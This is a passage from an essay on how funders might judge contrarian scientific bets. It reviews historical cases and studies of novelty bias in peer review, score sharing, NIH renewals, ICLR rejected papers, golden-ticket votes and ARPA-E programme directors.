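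A specific reply to the majority's best objection separates right bets from wrong ones better than any other sign in the table, though mRNA lacked one until 2005. Back-propagation answered the old complaint that nobody could train multilayer networks. Marshall and Warren answered the belief that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach by growing some taken from one. When another scientist found organic contamination in 25 of Deryagin's own samples, Deryagin replied that only those 25 were contaminated, which gave critics nothing new to test. A good reply gives them something to test, at least in principle, as Holmes's proposal of slow currents beneath the continents did, although nobody could test it in 1930.

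Some scientists think researchers should ignore a claim until it connects better to what they already know. Hook, in *Scientific Dissent*, adopts the biologist Gunther Stent's term "premature" for a claim that scientists can't connect to accepted knowledge by a simple series of logical steps. Stent thought scientists were right to ignore such claims because they would otherwise be overwhelmed. The chemist Michael Polanyi even defended his colleagues for rejecting a theory of his that later proved correct. Hook advises proponents either to build the missing connection or to find out why others can't reproduce their results.

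This is good advice for proponents. Karikó and Weissman followed something like it when they worked out why the immune system attacked their mRNA. But it would be bad if every funder followed it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team thought it had made new heavy elements. Ida Noddack correctly suggested that the team might have split the atom instead, and physicists ignored her. Hook considers their scepticism defensible. Perhaps it was, but somebody has to do the work that connects a premature claim to the rest of science, and that work usually costs money.

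### The people behind the idea

If anything, the proponents with stronger records were the ones who were wrong in these cases. Fleischmann, Lenat and Deryagin were distinguished, while Marshall was a trainee and Karikó's university had demoted her. This is probably another selection effect. Hardly anyone hears about it when an unknown researcher makes a wild claim and is wrong, so the well-known failures come disproportionately from researchers who were already prominent.

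Success in one subject is also a poor guide to judgement in another. Hook's examples include Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer. The Mayo Clinic tested this and found that it did not work. Luc Montagnier won a Nobel Prize for discovering HIV and later claimed that DNA solutions gave off electromagnetic signals even when too dilute to contain any DNA.

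Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has suggested a subtler way to use people's records. His essay *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* assumes that some people hold unpopular views because they reason well, and others because they are attracted to unpopular views in general. To tell them apart, he would poll ten thousand educated people on a long list of controversies, including a few whose answers he considers certain. He would then look at what the people who got those few right believe about the open questions. If they were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, for example, he would investigate it further.

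The proposal depends on the questions whose answers are supposedly certain. Yudkowsky would use atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality), and the impossibility of "zombies" physically identical to people but not conscious. Physicists who understand the mathematics still disagree about many-worlds, so at least one of his answers is not settled. He admits that the three have more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition, and that adding more varied questions raises the risk of including a wrong answer. People who know the questions can also give the approved answers without believing them.

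Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone running such a poll, and the table can't replace it, because a distinguished career in electrochemistry doesn't show how well someone has judged disputes. Minsky is the closest to a test case, since he took a view on two of the bets. He did badly on both, thinking multilayer networks were sterile and praising Cyc, but one person's record isn't enough to show a cluster.

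Support from adjacent fields is worth more when the outsiders can check the claim with their own tools. Bacteriologists could grow the ulcer bacterium themselves. In 1944, Oswald Avery's group reported that DNA could transfer inherited traits between bacteria. Hook writes that other microbiologists quickly repeated the work in other species, while most geneticists studied higher organisms and could do little with it. Schwinger and Lamb offered theories of how cold fusion might work, which is much weaker support than a successful experiment. The chemists who studied polywater's infrared pattern did run experiments, but they couldn't tell from a strange pattern whether the sample was pure.

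### Contrarians who expect to be right

In *How to Be a Usually Right Contrarian*, the economist Robin Hanson recommends learning the main results of many fields and looking for unnoticed contradictions between them. When two fields contradict each other, one must be wrong. Since established results are usually correct, a person who works out which field is more likely to be right can contradict the other and still have good odds.

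This advice does fairly well on the cases. Fleischmann and Pons were electrochemists making a claim about nuclear reactions, so it would favour the nuclear physicists, who were right about the missing neutrons. In the ulcer dispute, it would favour the bacteriologists on whether bacteria can live in the stomach. Continental drift is harder because the advice supports Wegener against sunken land bridges, which conflicted with what was known about the density of rocks, but also supports the physicists who correctly found his proposed forces too weak. The advice helps little with mRNA, because the fields didn't disagree about the obstacle. Hanson's evidence is his own work on subjects such as prediction markets, and he doesn't report how often the method has failed.

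Others have become much more sceptical. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how a blogger who used to take many contrarian views seriously found that the case for them kept falling apart on closer inspection. A clever attack on something people value is more fun to read than a long review confirming what everyone already believed, so contrarian views spread for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. The blogger had also pictured the majority as complacent officials, overlooking the very able people who had studied the subject for years and agreed with the majority. Hanson's *Why Be Contrarian?* describes a more general rule called "modesty", which holds that average opinion is usually a better guide than one's own judgement. Yudkowsky wrote a book arguing against this rule.

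A reader of the blogger's essay added that a contrarian who is both right and articulate will convince people, so the view stops being contrarian. Surviving contrarian views could therefore be less likely to be right than new ones. Suppose 5% of new contrarian bets are right, and that these win acceptance after ten years while the wrong ones last for forty. Then only about 1.3% of surviving contrarian bets would be right. If supporters instead abandon the wrong ones after two years, the figure is about 21%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so an idea's long survival as a minority view is not evidence for or against it.

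### Why the majority disagrees

Experts may reject an idea because the evidence is against it, nobody has the tools to test it, it offends their taste, or their careers and funding depend on something else. Usually several of these reasons apply at once, but they deserve very different weights.

Objections based on evidence deserve the most weight. The lack of neutrons was a good reason to doubt cold fusion, and failed replications were a good reason to doubt the early bacterial theories of ulcers. But evidence often counts against only one version of an idea. Turck and Rosenow had blamed the wrong bacteria, and Karikó's early mRNA lacked the modified building blocks. A funder should therefore check whether the evidence against an old proposal also applies to the new one.

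When the tools needed to test an idea don't exist, the majority's disbelief is weak evidence that the idea is false. Geologists in 1930 had no way to survey the seafloor in detail, and AI researchers in 1970 had no good method for training multilayer networks. In these cases, funding the tool, if anyone can afford it, is better than funding more arguments for the idea.

Expert taste is harder to weigh. Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement" that multilayer networks would fail, and some machine-learning researchers later found deep networks inelegant. Such intuition has some value because it steers people away from many bad ideas that nobody remembers. But if an expert can give no further reason, a small test is often worth its cost.

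Incentives can distort a field, as ARPA's concentration on symbolic AI may have done, but supporters of every failed idea can blame incentives too. Yudkowsky is generally pessimistic about judging contrarians by their explanation of why the establishment is wrong. He makes an exception for the complaint that a field has ignored its own carefully collected data for decades, and notes that he doesn't make this complaint about AI. One of his examples is Hanson's work on how little medical spending improves health. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* offers to bet against Hanson's view of medicine at nine to one, though some readers replied that critics had misrepresented it. So even when contrarians make this complaint, someone still has to examine the data. A simpler check is whether people who have studied the idea closely and have nothing to gain from the majority view also reject it. If they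 do, incentives are probably not the main reason for its unpopularity.

### What seven cases can't establish

A specific reply to the best objection, a surprising prediction that came true, and a willingness to run the decisive experiment are still some evidence that a bet is right. Replication by the same method, a named bottleneck and an eminent proponent appeared among both right and wrong bets. It would be a mistake to turn any of these signs into a probability.

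With only four right bets and three wrong ones, a sign could separate them by chance. If a sign appeared at random in exactly four of the seven cases, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that those were the four right bets. With seven independent signs of this kind, there is about an 18% chance that at least one would separate the cases perfectly. The real risk is higher because whoever fills in such a table already knows the outcomes and can choose the dates, the signs and what counts as "partly".

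Even a sign that appeared in all four right bets and none of the three wrong ones would be hard to use. It could still be present in as many as 63% of wrong bets in general, because at that rate three wrong bets would all lack it about one time in twenty. If 5% of contrarian bets are right and all of those have the sign, seeing it would raise the chance of success to between 8% and near certainty. The table can't narrow this range. It also can't be used to estimate how many contrarian bets are right, because its mix of successes and failures reflects which stories people chose to write down.

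## How reviewers and fields receive unusual work

Marshall and Karikó both believed that reviewers had turned down good work because it was unfamiliar. We can't tell from their histories whether they were right, because nobody knows how the same reviewers would have scored a more ordinary idea of equal quality. Researchers have since tried to measure this "novelty penalty", the lower score that reviewers give a proposal because it departs from existing work, by running experiments on reviewers and searching large records of grants and papers.

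### 150 proposals and 142 evaluators

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied a real competition at an American medical school, which asked for research ideas on a hormonal disease and received 150 short proposals. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

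To measure novelty, a librarian described each proposal with about 12 terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. The team listed every pair of terms (12 terms make 66 pairs) and calculated what share had never appeared together in 21 million earlier articles. An idea that applied a familiar method to a disease for the first time would therefore count as novel, but a contrarian idea might not. For example, the bacterial theory of ulcers would probably have looked fairly ordinary in 1982, because bacteria and ulcers had appeared together in earlier papers.

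After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features such as the number of references, the team estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. The penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), estimates a penalty of about seven places in the ranking of 150 for each standard deviation of novelty. It also estimates that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty.

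The 2.67-point estimate is fragile. Boudreau and colleagues could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was, and without the adjustments the penalty was only 0.25 points, which is within the margin of error. They argue that the adjustments remove other differences that hide the penalty, and they found that adding more adjustments generally made it larger. They may be right, but they had the necessary information only for authors from the host university, who wrote at most 72 of the proposals, a small number for so many adjustments. A penalty for very novel proposals is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

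The experiment gives a much firmer result about expertise. Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. The experiment assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so differences in proposal quality can't explain these gaps.

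Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more problems. Rivalry doesn't explain the data well, since scores fell gradually as evaluators got closer to the topic, with no sudden drop for direct competitors, and senior evaluators behaved like junior ones. A funder who sends one proposal to specialists and another to generalists should therefore expect lower scores from the specialists, even if the proposals are equally good.

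### What reviewers do with each other's scores

Grant reviewers often learn what their colleagues think before they settle on a score. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects scores in two medical research competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw a range of scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own. The researchers had made up these scores and varied them at random.

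Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Part of this gap comes from the design, because evaluators who had given very high scores never saw higher ones. Among evaluators with middling scores, who could have seen either, the changes were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The gap widened again when the team compared each evaluator's responses to different proposals. Lower scores probably influence evaluators more than higher ones, but perhaps not by much.

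This could hurt unusual ideas. Suppose two reviewers both give one proposal a 6, and give another an 8 and a 4, so each proposal averages 6. If the reviewers then see each other's scores and react as in the main result, the 8 falls to 7.24 and the 4 rises to 4.45. The proposal that divided them now averages about 5.85 and ranks below the one they both gave a 6.

In the second competition, Lane and colleagues also asked evaluators to explain their decisions. Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own discussed the proposal itself, often its weaknesses, in 85% of their comments. Those who saw scores like their own did so in only 62%, and in many of the rest they wrote only that they were confident or agreed with their colleagues.

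In 160 cases the invented scores matched the other reviewers' real scores, and in those cases 40 evaluators lowered their score and 14 raised it. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. The team didn't measure how risky the proposals were or track their outcomes, so nobody knows whether the new winners would have been worse, and the team's conclusion that sharing scores favours conservative projects is an inference.

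### Risks and strengths

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score two summaries of imaginary NIH proposals. One had no weaknesses. The other described a risky method, a risky choice of lead investigator, or both. When only the investigator was risky, 65% of reviewers scored that summary worse than the flawless one. The figure was 79% when only the method was risky and 88% when both were.

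The risks also affected reviewers' other judgments. They gave lower marks to the laboratory environment, although its description had not changed, and their marks for the project's importance and originality had less influence on the overall score. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* found a similar effect. When its reviewers scored the summaries again two weeks later, they were more consistent about the parts with weaknesses.

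Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks matter more to reviewers than strengths. Their experiment only partly supports this, because they varied the risks but not the strengths, so they can't tell how much an equally large improvement in a proposal's importance would have raised its score. Fewer than 8% of the scientists they invited completed the survey, and reading a summary of 300 to 400 words is not much like reviewing a real proposal.

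The summaries do resemble real proposals in one useful way. They described specific ways the project might fail, such as the treatment proving toxic, but described success only as having "high potential for translational impact". A specific failure is usually easier to describe than a specific benefit. Contrarian proposals have an extra disadvantage because most reviewers know the main objection before they start reading.

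Ranking proposals by their average score will also put risky ideas at a disadvantage if those ideas divide reviewers. Carson and colleagues (2023) make this argument about novel ideas in *Choose Your Moments*. They asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals and found that the researchers, unlike most funding agencies, didn't go by the average alone.

It isn't clear that novel ideas divide reviewers. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers disagreed more as the risks increased, while Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement about novel proposals than about ordinary ones. A golden ticket lets one enthusiastic reviewer fund a proposal alone, so it won't help a very novel idea that reviewers agree is poor.

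### Thirty-five years of NIH renewals

These experiments involved small grants or none at all. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined the main NIH grant for independent researchers, on which many laboratories depend, in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025). Their data cover 103,164 grant periods between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal. They measured risk in four ways, using the papers each grant produced, and adjusted for investigator, institution and field.

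| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most cited and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the papers it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Changing direction | Combinations of topics that the investigator had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
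| Standing out | Combinations of topics that no other funded researcher in the same area had proposed | 4.0 points lower |

All four differences are in the same direction. Standing out from the field, the measure closest to a contrarian bet, had the smallest penalty.

The penalty for changing direction was about the same when the NIH had funded an application that proposed a change, so reviewers were not just punishing investigators for spending the money on work they hadn't proposed. After 2012, machine-learning researchers who moved away from their earlier work tended to gain influence, but NIH investigators who did so were less likely to keep their funding.

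Novelty had the opposite effect from risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty by the share of topic pairs that had first appeared anywhere in the medical literature within the previous three years. Grants with a higher share were more likely to win renewal, and the effect was about as large as the penalty for risk. This may not contradict Boudreau and colleagues, because a pair of topics that first appeared two years ago may already be fashionable. The NIH could well reward people for joining a promising new area while penalizing those who work on something none of their colleagues study.

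Evidence from Europe is less encouraging for novel work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reviews studies of the European Research Council and a Swiss programme which found that applicants with riskier or more novel publication records were less likely to win grants. But those studies judged applicants by their past papers, and a researcher with a risky record can still submit a cautious proposal.

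The NIH data have a large gap. Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only grants that had already won funding once, and they couldn't distinguish investigators whose renewal the NIH refused from those who never applied for one. They argue that the real penalty is probably larger than their estimate, since reviewers may have rejected many of the riskiest proposals when they were first submitted. This is plausible but untested. In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Azoulay proposed that the NIH test it using its own records of all applications.

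### Whether the NIH penalty is too high

A lower renewal rate for risky work could reflect good judgement. Azoulay and Greenblatt give reasons to think that the NIH penalises risky work too heavily. One is that the penalty is larger for new investigators and tends to be larger for more novel research. Reviewers know least about the prospects of such work, so a funder has more to learn by supporting it. However, some of these comparisons are imprecise.

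The other reason is that, after renewal, papers from the riskier grants generally received more citations in patents, which suggests that they were more useful to industry. Azoulay and Greenblatt interpret this with an idea from the economist Gary Becker: if reviewers hold one group to a higher standard, the members who pass should do better than everyone else who passes.

This same pattern, in which risky projects win renewal less often but do better afterwards, can appear even when reviewers hold every project to the same standard. Suppose reviewers can see exactly how valuable each project will be and renew everything worth more than 50. The values of safe projects are spread evenly between 40 and 60, and those of risky projects between 10 and 80. The reviewers will renew half of the safe projects, with an average value of 55, but only 43% of the risky ones, with an average value of 65.

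Real reviewers can't see the future, so this doesn't prove that the NIH's penalty is correct. But the patent citations are weak evidence that it is too high. A better test would compare risky and safe projects that barely won renewal.

### Journals may be kinder than funders

Some good evidence suggests that peer review is not generally biased against novel work. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) used peer-review data from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if it cited journals that authors rarely cite together. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic, which suggests that the editors themselves favoured novelty.

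Funding and publishing may differ because a grant reviewer has to guess whether a strange idea will succeed, while a journal reviewer can look at the results. Some strange ideas also fail before they reach a journal, so journal reviewers never see them. If this explanation is right, the main obstacle for an unusual idea is getting enough money to produce the first results. Marshall's early rejections don't contradict this, since an average across 49 journals can include some very hostile reviews. The novelty of a paper's reference list is also a poor measure of how much its claims annoy specialists.

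### Recognition that comes late

Published work can still go unnoticed. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan measured a paper's novelty by whether its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. As Ke, Pan and Mao summarise the results, novel papers did not receive significantly more citations than others at first, but were more likely to become highly cited in the long term. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

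That last finding and the study of 49 journals can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared manuscripts submitted to the same journals, and researchers may send very unusual papers to less prestigious journals. The two studies also defined novelty differently.

When unusual work does get attention, it often comes from another field. Wang and colleagues found that the later success of novel papers came mainly from citations outside their discipline. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues surveyed sleeping beauties and found that many of the most extreme cases became important outside the discipline where they first appeared. A funder who asks only researchers in a paper's home field whether it mattered could therefore miss much of its value, even years later.

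Neither study shows how often fields overlook good ideas, because both include only published papers. Novel papers do better on average in the long term, but that doesn't mean a particular neglected paper is likely to be valuable. Most papers with few citations after ten years will still have few after thirty.

### After a leading scientist dies

A field's leaders might discourage unusual work without ever reviewing it. This is hard to study because fields with dominant leaders differ from other fields in many ways. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compares publication in the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with publication in similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. Since these deaths were mostly unrelated to the state of the science, the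 loss of the scientist probably caused any change that followed.

After the star died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield. Other scientists published about 8% more on average. Many of them were newcomers to the subfield. They drew on different earlier literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues thought it more likely that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist on that scientist's own subject than that the star had been blocking rivals, because few of these stars held posts that let them control grants or journals when they died. Fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's former collaborators were a close group or held influential positions.

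The Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* cites this research as evidence that senior leaders can slow innovation, and recommends encouraging them to move to new topics. The study supports the idea that leaders keep some good outside work away, but it doesn't show that they harm their fields overall, because a leader may have contributed a great deal before the outsiders arrived. It also provides little evidence about contrarian bets, since the newcomers' ideas may have been respectable elsewhere.

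### When a low score is a mistake

A novelty penalty is an error only if novel proposals do better than their scores imply. Reviewers who mark them down may be misunderstanding them or correctly predicting that most will fail. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out the second possibility, because they never observed how good the proposals were.

Whether the penalty is a mistake also depends on what the funder wants. Lee Fleming's 2001 study of patents found that unfamiliar combinations of technologies were less successful on average, but their success varied more, so they produced more breakthroughs. In a hypothetical example, 100 ordinary proposals would yield 60 useful results and one breakthrough, while 100 novel ones would yield 30 useful results and three breakthroughs. A reviewer who scores proposals by their chance of a useful result would correctly rank the ordinary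 ones higher, but a funder who values a breakthrough more than 15 useful results should still choose the novel ones.

Evidence is missing on what happens to novel proposals that receive low scores, and rejection makes it difficult to collect. Boudreau and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which between a third and a half of rejected applicants gave up the line of work. Those who continue may have unusually good ideas or connections, so their success is weak evidence about the rest. To measure reviewers' error properly, a funder would have to support some proposals regardless of their scores, perhaps by lottery, and compare their results with those of higher-scoring proposals many years later.

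## What happened when funders used different selection rules

Most funders rank proposals by the average of their reviewers' scores and fund them in that order until the money runs out. A funder who suspects that this misses good work could fund proposals a little further down the list, let one reviewer or staff member overrule the panel, or draw lots. Which method finds the most good work depends on how well the scores predict a project's success and whether anyone knows something the average leaves out.

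### How well scores predict results

*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) compared the scores of 6,873 NIH grants for heart research with the number of highly cited papers each grant produced. If someone picked one successful and one unsuccessful grant at random and guessed that the one with the better score was the successful one, they would be right 52% of the time (an "area under the curve" of 0.52), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Grants with better scores produced slightly more highly cited papers, but they also had larger budgets, and scores had no relation to the number of such papers per million dollars.

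Other studies of funded grants had mixed results. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found an area under the ROC curve of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, for 102,740 NIH grants scored in the best 20%. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, found a moderate correlation between scores and citations among 227 projects from another research programme.

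All of these studies left out the rejected proposals, so they don't show that reviewers can hardly tell good proposals from bad ones. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, illustrate this problem using an old test for trainee pilots. The correlation between test scores and completing the training was 0.64 among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. The test was equally good in both cases, but the second figure excluded the people it would have screened out.

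NIH grants have the same problem, since 97% of the funded applications that Lindner and Nakamura studied had scores in the best 30%. The few funded applications with worse scores were probably much better than most applications that scored as badly. Between the 35th and 40th percentiles, NIH officials funded only about one application in 32, presumably the ones they thought most promising, and they often negotiated changes before funding them. Scores may therefore be useful for identifying the worst proposals even if they are nearly useless for ranking the best.

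### Rejected papers at a machine-learning conference

Researchers can compare rules for rescuing rejected work only if they know what became of that work. Funders rarely know, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes reviewers' scores for both rejected and accepted papers. Most of these papers circulate online even if rejected, so other researchers can still cite them.

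Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, used 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020 because of its unusual scoring scale. Wang worked out which papers each rule would have chosen if the conference had had a few more places. A 10% budget would add one place for every ten papers accepted, or 686 places across all the years.

Wang compared four rules with a lottery among all the rejected papers:

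- Panel mean: choose the papers with the highest average scores.
- Highest score: choose the papers with the best single review.
- Score variance: choose the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, in either direction.
- Minority support: choose the papers with the largest gap between the highest score and the second highest.

Minority support is meant to measure one reviewer's enthusiasm for a paper the others don't want, which is what a golden ticket would act on. The gap between reviewers' scores depends partly on the number of reviewers and their average score, so Wang estimated the expected gap for each combination of the two, subtracted it from the actual gap, and ranked papers by the remainder.

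Three invented panels show how the rules differ. Each has three reviewers who score a paper from 1 to 10, and there is one extra place.

| Panel | Scores | Mean | Highest | Gap between top two | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 8, 4, 4 | 5.3 | 8 | 4 | 3.6 |
| C | 7, 7, 1 | 5.0 | 7 | 0 | 8.0 |

Funders who select by panel mean choose paper A, which nobody loves or hates. Those who select by minority support or highest score choose B. The means are so close together that Wang's adjustment would hardly matter here. Funders who select by variance choose C, which two reviewers liked and one thought terrible. A lottery gives each paper a one-in-three chance.

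Wang judged the rules by papers' citation percentiles over a two-year window. A paper at the 70th percentile had more citations than about 70% of that year's submissions. The next table gives each rule's average gain over the lottery, in percentile points.

| Rule | Gain at a 1% budget | Gain at a 10% budget | 95% interval at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 10.7 | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest score | 9.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
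| Score variance | 0.7 | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Minority support | 3.8 | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

At the 10% budget, papers chosen by the panel mean ranked 7.75 citation percentile points higher on average than those chosen by minority support (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Citation percentiles among rejected papers have a standard deviation of about 26 points, so a random paper from the first group would rank above a random paper from the second only about 58% of the time.

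Minority support did about as well as the lottery. Wang counted two rules as equivalent if the plausible difference between them was under five points either way. Minority support met this standard at the 10% budget and narrowly missed it at 5%. It would have failed a three-point standard at both budgets, and Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results. So the data rule out a large average benefit from minority support at the 10% budget, but not a small one.

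The highest score did well, even though minority support did not, because papers with a very good review usually have good reviews in general. The panel mean accounts for about 59% of the variation in the highest score. Once Wang removed the part of the highest score that the mean and the number of reviewers could predict, its advantage disappeared.

Wang also matched pairs of papers with the same panel mean, year and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above that year's estimated threshold for acceptance. For example, a paper with scores of 7, 5 and 3 might be matched with one scored 5, 5 and 5. Among the 698 pairs with known outcomes, the difference in citations was almost exactly zero (0.17 points). The comparison is clean, but it tests a weak kind of support, because 62% of all the rejected papers had at least one reviewer who scored them above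 the threshold.

A simple explanation for these results is that each score combines a judgement of the paper with noise. Averaging several scores cancels some of the noise, while choosing the paper whose top score is furthest above its other scores tends to select for noise.

Selecting by score variance gave more puzzling results. It beat minority support by about three points and fell nearly five points short of the panel mean. It clearly beat the lottery in some of Wang's smaller samples but not in the full one. Perhaps papers like C, with several supporters and one harsh critic, are better bets than papers like B, though Wang didn't test this directly. Disagreement could still be useful when a funder combines it with the average score. The biomedical researchers in *Choose Your Moments* gave it only a small weight, accepting an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit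 of variance. Nobody has checked whether their preferences would lead to better research.

### Papers, proposals and missing outcomes

The ICLR study is the best available comparison of these rules, but funders should be careful about applying it to grants, because a conference paper already has results that reviewers can inspect. The case for golden tickets is strongest when there are no results yet and one reviewer sees a possibility that the others don't.

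ICLR reviewers didn't have golden tickets, either. A reviewer with only one ticket would have to pick a favourite, whereas Wang's rule counts every isolated high score as support. The data don't show which reviews came from the same person, so some of the apparent enthusiasts may simply give everyone high scores. A real golden ticket could therefore do better than minority support did.

One study of real grants favours funding further down the list, at least as far as the runners-up. Wang describes how the 2009 US stimulus programme allowed the NIH's heart institute to fund 165 grants that would normally have missed the cut-off. These grants were shorter and smaller than the 458 that met it, but the study found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar.

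Missing outcomes could also have skewed these results, because Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Coverage was at least 96% in each year up to 2021 and fell to between 55% and 61% from 2022. If missing papers were creating the panel mean's advantage, it should shrink in the more complete data, but it grows to 11 points when the sample stops at 2022. Of the 686 papers that minority support chose, 231 have no known outcome. For the rule to beat the lottery by five points, those 231 would have to rank about 18 points above the average rejected paper that has a record. This is possible, since a lone supporter might be right about exactly the papers that are hardest to trace, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

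The choice of outcome is a bigger problem. ICLR's reviewers belong to the same community as the people who later cite its papers, so a paper that suits that community's taste will tend to do well with both. A two-year window is also far too short to capture the late recognition that Ke, Ferrara and colleagues found.

Average percentiles also hide rare successes. Suppose a rule chooses 100 papers, and one is an exceptional paper at the 100th percentile where a lottery would have chosen one at the 50th. The average would rise by only half a point, much too little for Wang to detect, even if that one paper were worth more than the other 99 together. Wang acknowledges that the study can't rule out this kind of benefit, which is what supporters of golden tickets care about most.

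### Golden tickets in use

The Danish Villum Foundation has used golden tickets since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. Three reviewers score each application without knowing who wrote it. The foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* explains that each panel member also has one "decisive vote" for an application that seems particularly promising. The foundation tries to fund every application that receives one, according to its chart of the selection process. Grants are worth one to two million Danish kroner and last up to two years, and the foundation has awarded at least 298 of them.

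This programme could provide the direct evidence that ICLR can't, but it hasn't yet. Researchers at Aarhus University interviewed 24 recipients about their experience of the grant, and Carter Bloch and colleagues used interviews and surveys in a 2026 study to examine how recipients saw risk. Neither study shows whether projects funded through a decisive vote turned out better than the ones they displaced. The US National Science Foundation proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request.

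Reviewers would have many opportunities to use golden tickets. Wang found one public set of individual votes on rejected grant proposals, from Switzerland, in which 53 of 239 proposals had at least one vote above the funding line. A funder could learn much more by funding a random half of the proposals that receive golden tickets and tracking all of them.

### Programme directors who overrule reviewers

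At ARPA-E, the American energy agency that later funded work on cold fusion, programme directors recommend what to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. The directors are technical experts who typically serve for three years. They collect outside reviews and read the applicants' replies before making their recommendations. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%.

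The directors often used their freedom. Goldstein and Kearney called a funded project "promoted" if it would not have been chosen on average score alone, and 55% of the 165 completed projects were promoted. Among proposals with the same average, the directors tended to choose those that reviewers disagreed on. They liked proposals with at least one very high score and didn't seem to mind a very low one. They were also more likely to fund a proposal if a reviewer had called it "creative", after allowing for its average score.

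Promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and commercial progress such as private investment. The main exception was projects with a low minimum score, which were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. They were also somewhat less likely to produce at least one of the three results, though that evidence is weaker. With fifteen comparisons, one or two differences like these could easily arise by chance.

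But these results don't rule out a loss. Projects promoted from a low average score were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication than similar projects, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Most of the projects were also too recent to show whether they would transform energy technology, which is the agency's aim. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't see how the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down would have done if funded.

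The ARPA-E and ICLR results could easily both be right, though they seem to conflict. An ARPA-E director reads the proposal, the written criticisms and the reply, and can ignore a critic who has misunderstood the idea, whereas Wang's rule uses only the scores. Even if a lone high score is mostly noise, a capable person who looks into the reasons behind it may still find the cases where it isn't. The directors also had to cover several technical approaches within a programme, so they sometimes had a good reason to choose a lower-scoring proposal that differed from the rest. Individual reviewers saw only a few proposals each, so they couldn't have made that comparison.

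### Funding people for longer

Some funders choose researchers instead of projects and give them time to fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) begins with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but unanimously disliked the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. A golden ticket would not have helped, because no reviewer supported the project. He needed the freedom to spend the grant on work the reviewers expected to fail.

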